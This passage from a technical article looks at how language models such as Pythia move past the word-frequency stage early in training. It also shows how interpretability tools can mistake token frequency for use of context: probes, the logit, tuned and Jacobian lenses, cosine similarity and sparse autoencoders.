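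The readout was still changing before then, and its main directions moved most between steps 128 and 512. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, many features were strongest between steps 16 and 128 and weakened between steps 128 and 512. He et al. suggest that these short-lived features may reflect the unigram stage. The timing fits, but no one has tested whether the features carry word frequencies. Their share also varied between dictionaries, from 24% of the features in the main Pythia-1B dictionary to only 0.02% in one fitted from step 256 onwards.

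The readout rows also came to reflect what words mean. Before training, a probe on Pythia-160M's readout rows could not recognise any of 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals. All 35 were decodable by step 1,000, and for 33 of them decoding improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. As the model leaves the unigram stage, its readout learns to treat related words alike, which it must do to raise the logits of a whole class of words in a suitable context.

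The dictionary also helped show how small the relevant part of a hidden state can be. He and colleagues picked the eight features that contributed most to the finished readout's choice of verb and removed those features' directions from Pythia-1B's step-1,000 hidden states. This removed at most 1% of a hidden state's length, but the accuracy of the model's own readout fell from 78.1% to 50.0% on the prompts they tested.

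### Training the readout faster or slower

Checkpoints of one model can't show whether the readout's learning speed affects when information appears in the predictions. He and colleagues therefore trained models with 31 million parameters from the same initial weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. In three runs, they changed only the readout's learning rate, setting it to 0.25, 1 or 4 times its normal value.

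| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Gap between probe and readout closes by | Final loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | Step 2,048 | 3.405 |
| 1× | 64 | Step 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | Step 1,024 | 3.369 |

The researchers used a probe to predict which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and compared its accuracy with how often the model's top prediction was in the correct class. At steps 256 and 512, the gap between the two was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. A fourth run, with the normal rate and half the usual warmup, had the same median peak as the normal run and a final loss of 3.350.

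This is the only experiment so far to change the readout's speed and measure both sides of the gap, and its results fall in the expected order. But the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The readout also holds a large share of the parameters in such small models, which may exaggerate its influence. The final losses also come from runs that stopped while the learning rate was still near its peak.

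The experiment gives less evidence about context. Frequency class is a coarse property, and the current token alone helps predict it. At step 128, the run with the fast readout had a loss 1.20 nats below the normal run and 2.08 nats below the slow one. Much of that advantage could come from learning word frequencies sooner, since that is most of what a model learns at this point. A faster readout also changes the gradients that reach the earlier layers, so the hidden states differed across the three runs.

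### How much a later readout adds at step 256

Readout swaps on ordinary text test the model closer to the unigram stage. He and colleagues took Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 256, when the model's loss on random text was still near its lowest, and decoded them with later readouts. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats. If this were typical, the early hidden states would contain much information that the model's own readout did not use.

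The average gain isn't typical of English, which made up only 2.3% of the test tokens. On the English text, the best later readout lowered the loss by 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73. Nearly all of the average gain came from seven languages written in neither the Latin nor the Cyrillic alphabet, with Thai gaining as much as 2.54 nats. Pythia's training corpus is about 97% English, so its readout may have needed more training to learn the tokens of other scripts.

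The 31-million-parameter runs agree with the English result. At the normal learning rate, no later readout improved on the model's own by more than 0.05 nats. In the run with the slow readout, applying the step-512 readout to step-256 hidden states lowered the loss by 0.91 nats. By comparison, the loss in the run with the fast readout fell by about another 1.8 nats after step 512.

On English text and with ordinary training, a late readout recovers very little of what predictions lack at step 256. The hidden states may still have contained other useful context, because a later readout has learned to work with later hidden states, and the agreement prompts show that every available readout can miss something a probe finds easily. To measure how much usable context there was, researchers would have to freeze the early hidden states and train a new readout on them, preferably with plenty of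 text.

### Does decodable context fall after step 0?

If probes could decode less about earlier words during the unigram stage than before training, that would be evidence of context suppression in the hidden states. Otherwise, the results would suggest that predictions lack context because of the readout or its alignment with the hidden states. On the fixed and varied phrases, the probe's accuracy rose from near chance at step 0 to at least 93% at step 512. But because accuracy started near chance, these tasks can't show a loss relative to step 0, and He and colleagues don't report exact accuracies for the steps in between.

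Other studies have probed models at many checkpoints, mostly for grammar and word meaning. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed BERT-style models trained with five random seeds, using checkpoints from step 0 onwards. Probes for parts of speech and for coreference (which words refer to the same thing) scored above 60% F1 even on the untrained models. The researchers attribute this to probes memorising each word's embedding, which is random but constant. Scores rose steeply only between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

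Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used probes that could draw on all the layers and learned how much weight to give each one. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the weights for every task shifted towards the lower half of the network. The researchers infer that context becomes useful from the bottom layers upwards. But the weights only compare layers with each other, so the same shift would occur if the upper layers had temporarily become less informative.

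In the smaller Pythia models, van der Wal and colleagues found that similar probes began to improve on the untrained baseline only around step 1,000. By then the hidden states already encoded much linguistic information, but performance on a test of gender agreement was still low. The results were similar across seeds and model sizes, which makes them the best evidence for small language models. They show no sign of a large early loss of context, but these probes also combined all the layers, so if context had disappeared from the last layer, a probe could have relied on the others. For several tasks, the current word is also a strong clue even without context.

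In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed individual layers of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints from step 1 onwards. To discount memorisation, they subtracted the score of a second probe trained on random labels that stayed fixed for each type of word or word sequence. The difference usually increased steadily during training, which counts against a general loss of information. But it could miss a loss that affected memorised details and linguistic properties equally, because both scores would fall together.

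They also measured how strongly the loss acts on the directions that a probe uses. Their measure, Concept Energy, compares the share of the gradient along those directions with the share expected for random ones, and subtracts the same quantity for the random-label probe. During the first 32 steps, it was close to zero for most properties, but for unigram and bigram log-probability it rose from step 16. For grammatical and semantic categories, it mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. Training thus seems to act first on directions related to frequency, but this doesn't show that it removes context from the other directions.

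Internal changes can also precede changes in a model's outputs. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes a small transformer that learned bigrams during its first 900 training steps. Removing its information about position began to affect the loss only after that. The study also found signs that the groundwork for copying from earlier text was in place before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

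*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a temporary loss inside the hidden states. The study fitted a shared dictionary of features to the middle-layer hidden states of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. Features already present in the untrained model suddenly weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most other features began to form near step 1,000, and those that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000.

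Step 128 falls within the period when Pythia's predictions are closest to word frequencies, so the drop could reflect context suppression. But the weakening features could equally be ones from the untrained model that respond only to the current token, in which case no context is lost. Ge and colleagues also measured the strength of features, and information can remain perfectly decodable when it weakens.

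None of these studies settles whether training suppresses context in the hidden states. The task about two people suits this question better than most. Each pair of prompts contains the same words in a different order and ends with the same token, so to reach 92% at step 0, even the untrained model's last hidden state must record something about the order of the earlier words. He and colleagues treated that high starting level as a reason for caution about the gap between probe and readout, but it helps in testing for suppression because a fall between steps 64 and 256 would be visible.

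## How the frequency stage misleads tools for reading hidden states

A linear probe tests for one property at a time, so researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for. Broader tools include lenses, which turn a hidden state into a list of likely words; cosine similarity, which compares whole states; and sparse autoencoders, which split a state into parts that people can try to name. With any of these, researchers can mistake an effect of word frequency or the current token for an effect of context. The risk is greatest early in training, when frequency and the current token account for most of what a model has learned.

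### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. Because the hidden states at all layers have the same number of coordinates, the lens can leave out the remaining layers and apply the final normalisation and the readout straight away:

logit lens(h) = readout × norm(h)

In GPT-2, the predictions usually improved from layer to layer. After the text "model with 175", one intermediate layer's top prediction was "million". The earliest layers produced either simple predictions or nonsense.

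Common words can top the logit lens's ranking for reasons unrelated to the text. In GPT-2, the usual version of the lens adds the final normalisation layer's bias, which favours common words, to any hidden state. If a middle layer stores context along directions that the readout doesn't use, this bias determines the ranking.

The lens also replaces the output of all later layers with zero. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that if those layers add much the same vector every time, the model may rely on it as a constant. They averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average final prediction. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two were 4 to 5 bits apart. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

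This error can also hide the influence of token frequency. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. Belrose's group found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top-ranked token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers.

At a checkpoint in the unigram stage, the readout favours common tokens, so the lens may show them at every layer regardless of what those layers contain. A simple check is to apply the lens to a layer's average hidden state and to random vectors of the same length. If "the" and the comma still rank highest, their ranking doesn't depend on the text.

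### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for differences between layers. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix *A* and a vector *b*:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Training minimizes the KL divergence between the output and the model's own final prediction. The resulting predictions were much less biased than the logit lens's and had lower perplexity.

A tuned lens produces common words when a hidden state contains no information the lens can use. Its best constant output is then the average of the model's final predictions, which is close to the unigram distribution in a well-trained model. Common words at an early layer may therefore reflect the lens's failure to decode the hidden state rather than a prediction made at that layer.

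This matters for how we read Gupta and colleagues' main result. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the tuned lens's top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with guesses based on frequency and refines them as it gathers context. They made two checks for bias in the lens:

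- They compared the average probability of each token at early layers with its average in the final predictions, and found that the two matched. A lens that always output the unigram distribution would nearly pass this check too.
- They trained a new lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less in the loss. It was still the second most common top guess in early layers. This is better evidence, but the readout rows of common words partly share a direction, so a lens that learns to favour "of" and "and" may favour "the" as well.

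Counting only top guesses also exaggerates the role of frequency. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. A pure frequency predictor would give them a quarter of the probability, but its top guess would be one of them every time. The lens's figure of 75% therefore implies that its guesses already reflected some information about the text, though possibly only the current token.

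A stricter check would train a second lens with only the vector *b*, which gives the same prediction at every position. The difference in loss between the two lenses would measure what the hidden state contributes. A third lens with a separate vector for each current token would show how much of that contribution comes from context.

At an early checkpoint, the tuned lens has a more basic limitation, because it learns to imitate the model's own output. If the model predicts only word frequencies, the lens will learn to produce word frequencies from every layer, even one that encodes the subject's number perfectly. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that the lens would not learn more than the model had. The lens therefore measures what the model expresses in its output, and can miss other information in the hidden states.

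Training a new readout to predict the actual next token would avoid this problem, but Belrose and colleagues found that this took considerably more steps and larger batches than training a tuned lens, and often gave worse results. If a new readout recovers little context from early hidden states, it may just need more training.

### A failed replication of the J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens estimates how a small change in a hidden state *h* would affect the model's final-layer hidden states at the same and later positions. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix *J* per layer, and the lens applies the model's final normalisation and readout to *J h*. The paper reports that the J-lens finds meaningful content in earlier layers where the logit lens fails,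 although its output is still noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

An informal attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2 did not find this advantage. It compared how highly each lens ranked the token the model went on to predict, using 60 test prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter model and at 22 of 23 in the 355-million-parameter model.

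The J-lens seemed to improve when the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in *J*, beating the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces.

The score rewarded this because the model's own predictions are often common tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that the 100 most common tokens make up roughly 40% of Wikipedia text and the 1,000 most common about 60%. A fixed list of tokens ordered by frequency would therefore give the actual next token a median rank between 100 and 1,000 without using the text. At early layers, the full J-lens did worse than this, with median ranks in the thousands.

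Both lenses add a bias at the end, and this bias correlated with log-frequency at 0.66. When the replication subtracted it, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Much of both lenses' apparent success at that layer came from a constant preference for common tokens. The J-lens still did worse at every layer, so frequency doesn't explain the difference between them.

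This is weak evidence against the J-lens in general. The replication estimated *J* from at most 150 sequences, and both models were small and from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well. Anthropic's researchers also describe the J-lens as finding concepts that are neither the input nor the next token, so ranking the next token isn't a full test. But the J-lens did worse on tokens further ahead, too.

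### Very large activations are a separate problem

Massive activations are a few coordinates with extreme, nearly constant values, mostly at the first token or at delimiters, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of a typical activation in the same layer. Normalisation turns the hidden states that contain them into sparse, nearly constant vectors (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). A lens applied at such a position will show much the same words for any text, whether or not those words are common.

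Macocco and colleagues point out that the outlier coordinates that favour "the" in Pythia-12B differ from massive activations. Massive activations usually appear at particular tokens in middle layers and affect predictions indirectly through attention.

Both large values and frequency probably contributed to the misleading J-lens result. The entries of *J* that remained after the cut mostly involved two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates. If the lens depends on only a few coordinates that hardly change, its output will hardly change. The final bias would then explain why the output consisted of common tokens. Removing the coordinates and the bias one at a time would test this explanation.

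Leaving out the first 32 positions when estimating *J* also improved the average median rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, as we would expect if massive activations at the first token had distorted the estimate. A good routine check is therefore to exclude the first position and any hidden states of extreme length, then count how many different tokens the lens ranks first.

### Cosine similarity and the shared mean

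The hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) from the first section have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the average hidden state over a large body of text is (10, 0), subtracting it from both leaves only the parts that differ, (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

The average has to come from many texts, because subtracting the average of just two vectors always leaves them pointing in opposite directions, even if their difference is noise. Reporting the lengths of the centred vectors also helps, since centring can make a tiny difference look as important as a large one.

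Centring removes what all hidden states share, but it leaves the identity of the current token. Suppose the first coordinate is shared, the second records whether the current token is "cabinet" or "street", and the third records whether the subject is plural:

| | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| "cabinet" | (10, 5, 1) | (10, 5, −1) |
| "street" | (10, −5, 1) | (10, −5, −1) |

The similarities then depend on which average we subtract:

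| | Same token, different subject number | Different token, same subject number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing subtracted | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Overall average subtracted | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| Each token's own average subtracted | −1 | 1 |

Subtracting the overall average from hidden states makes the token stand out, but context still has little effect on their similarity. The effect of context becomes clear only after subtracting each token's average. Ordinary centred similarity could therefore rise or fall during training because the model distinguishes tokens less or more, with no change in its use of context.

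### Full and truncated context

A more direct way to measure the effect of context is to keep the current token and remove earlier text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a model on text from Pythia's training corpus, then ran it again on only the last few tokens. They compared the two hidden states at the final token, after subtracting the average hidden state from each.

With five tokens left, similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually over the first ten layers, then roughly levelled off, with a small rise in the last layer. Even in the early layers it stayed below 1, so more distant text had some effect there too. With only the current token left, similarity was much lower, even just after the first layer. Early layers therefore make substantial use of nearby tokens.

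The team suggests squaring the similarity to interpret it. If two hidden states each contained 100 independent, equally sized pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 would mean they share about 81 of them.

With ten tokens of context left, similarity after the first layer was very high for ordinary words and word fragments, lower for common words such as "of", and lowest for punctuation. Punctuation may have been lowest because a comma or full stop collects information about the clause before it. But full stops and line breaks can also develop unusually large hidden states, and truncation may change which ones do. An average over all tokens would mix the effect of these large states with the use of context.

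Truncation also moves the current token to an earlier position, which can change the hidden state by itself. Replacing the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length avoids this, as the cabinet sentences do on a small scale. With either method, researchers should run the same test on the untrained model for comparison.

The same two runs also produce two sets of predictions, so researchers can check whether a change in the hidden states affects the predictions. A change that doesn't affect them may be random rather than useful.

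### Sparse autoencoders and the current token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that many features mostly reflect the current token. They fed models each token alone after a start-of-text marker, recorded its hidden state, and compared the recorded states with the last hidden states of 38,000 ordinary prompts. Each prompt's hidden state was very similar to that of some token presented alone, and the prompt's own last token was often among the closest matches.

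Dooms and Wilhelm call the state of a token presented alone a "unigram", referring to which token the model has just read, not to how often tokens occur. A bigram predictor's hidden states may depend only on the current token, in which case they match these "unigrams" exactly, even though its predictions differ from the unigram distribution. A model that predicts only word frequencies could have the same hidden state after every token, so the state would contain no information about which token it had just read.

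Centring could explain part of the difference between this high similarity and Google DeepMind's finding that the current token alone gives a poor match. Dooms and Wilhelm appear to have used ordinary, uncentred cosine similarity, which includes the component that all hidden states share. They also found that the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the hidden state throughout GPT-2 small.

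Common tokens and short sequences occur so often in the training data of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that it reduces its error most by learning features for them. For one widely used SAE on GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. A researcher could mistake such a feature for a concept the model has learned, or wrongly conclude that the model represents little context because the SAE found little.

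Their solution is to add a table with one vector for each token:

reconstruction = features + constant + vector for the current token

Each vector starts as the hidden state of that token alone, so the features mainly have to account for what context adds. With this change, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token presented alone, and SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, the average complexity of one type rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, though the sample is small.

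The opening marker matters because the first position often contains massive activations that obscure the token. In further tests, a token's hidden state matched ordinary hidden states much better when almost any token, even a random one, came before it than when nothing did.

Even an untrained model can produce features that look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including step-0 checkpoints and versions with randomised weights. Each feature's score measured how well an explanation written by a language model predicted where the feature was active. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, though the gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M.

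In a control, every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests a consistent vector for each token is enough to produce features that are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads across tokens. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 2.08 nats. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, but features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Researchers studying an early checkpoint should train the same SAE at step 0 and compare both the scores and the entropy.

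### Checking one early checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Pythia-160M uses context at step 256. These six steps combine the checks, starting with the cheapest.

One way to test whether a model uses the text it is given is to compare its loss with the unigram entropy *H*, calculated from the token frequencies of the test text itself. No predictor that ignores the text can have a loss below *H*, so a lower loss proves that the predictions depend on at least the current token. A higher loss doesn't prove that the model ignores the text, because it may gain from context in some places and lose more in others.

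**2. Measure the divergence from unigram and bigram predictions.** Let *D* be the average KL divergence from the unigram distribution to the model's predictions. Then

g = H + D − loss

is how much more log-probability the model gives the correct token than a token drawn by frequency. This is the same *g* as in the earlier calculation of what random context dependence costs. If H = 7.6, D = 0.3 and the loss is 7.7, *g* is 0.2 nats. The model is then getting some information from the text, although it predicts worse than a table of word frequencies would. If *g* is zero, whatever dependence on the text remains does not help on average. Repeating the measurement at neighbouring checkpoints shows whether *D* falls and then rises, as it does in a unigram stage. If the predictions lie closer to the bigram distribution, most of *g* may come from the current token.

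**3. Centring the hidden states** involves excluding the first position and hidden states of extreme length, subtracting the overall average and each token's own average in turn, and then recording the length and similarity of the remaining vectors.

**4. Changing the earlier text.** This test replaces the earlier text, keeps the current token and position the same, and measures how much the hidden states and predictions change. It also checks whether the original text gives a lower loss than the replacement. The test should be repeated at step 0.

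A good test of a probe for a specific property uses words the probe has not seen, and compares its accuracy with that of probes on the step-0 states and on the prompt's tokens.

A sixth experiment would apply several later readouts to the step-256 states, with and without rotating them to match the original, and then train a new readout on the frozen states.

He and colleagues recommend reporting the model's own accuracy, a probe with its step-0 baseline, and a range of readouts on the same states. The other steps help to separate context from frequency and the current token. Together, the results could support these conclusions:

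| Results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Changing the earlier text leaves both hidden states and predictions almost unchanged, and probes and new readouts find nothing | Context is probably missing from the last hidden state |
| Predictions barely change, but a probe clearly beats its step-0 and prompt-token controls | The tested property is present and unused |
| The same, and a new readout has a lower loss with the original earlier text than with a replacement | The hidden states also contain unused context that helps with ordinary prediction |
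| A probe succeeds, but no better than at step 0 | Random weights may be passing the information along, so there is no evidence of learning |
| The original earlier text gives a lower loss than the replacement | The predictions already use context, even if they are close to word frequencies |
| The effect of earlier text on predictions falls below its step-0 level, but probes do as well as before | Training has suppressed context in the predictions, but not the tested information in the hidden states |
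| Probes and new readouts recover clearly less about earlier text than at step 0 | Training has suppressed context in the hidden states |

A change in cosine similarity alone supports none of these conclusions. If hidden states vary with the earlier text but the probes fail, the result is inconclusive, because the information may concern a property the probes don't test for or take a form that a linear probe can't detect. Researchers could repeat the procedure on the PolyPythias runs to see how much the results depend on chance.
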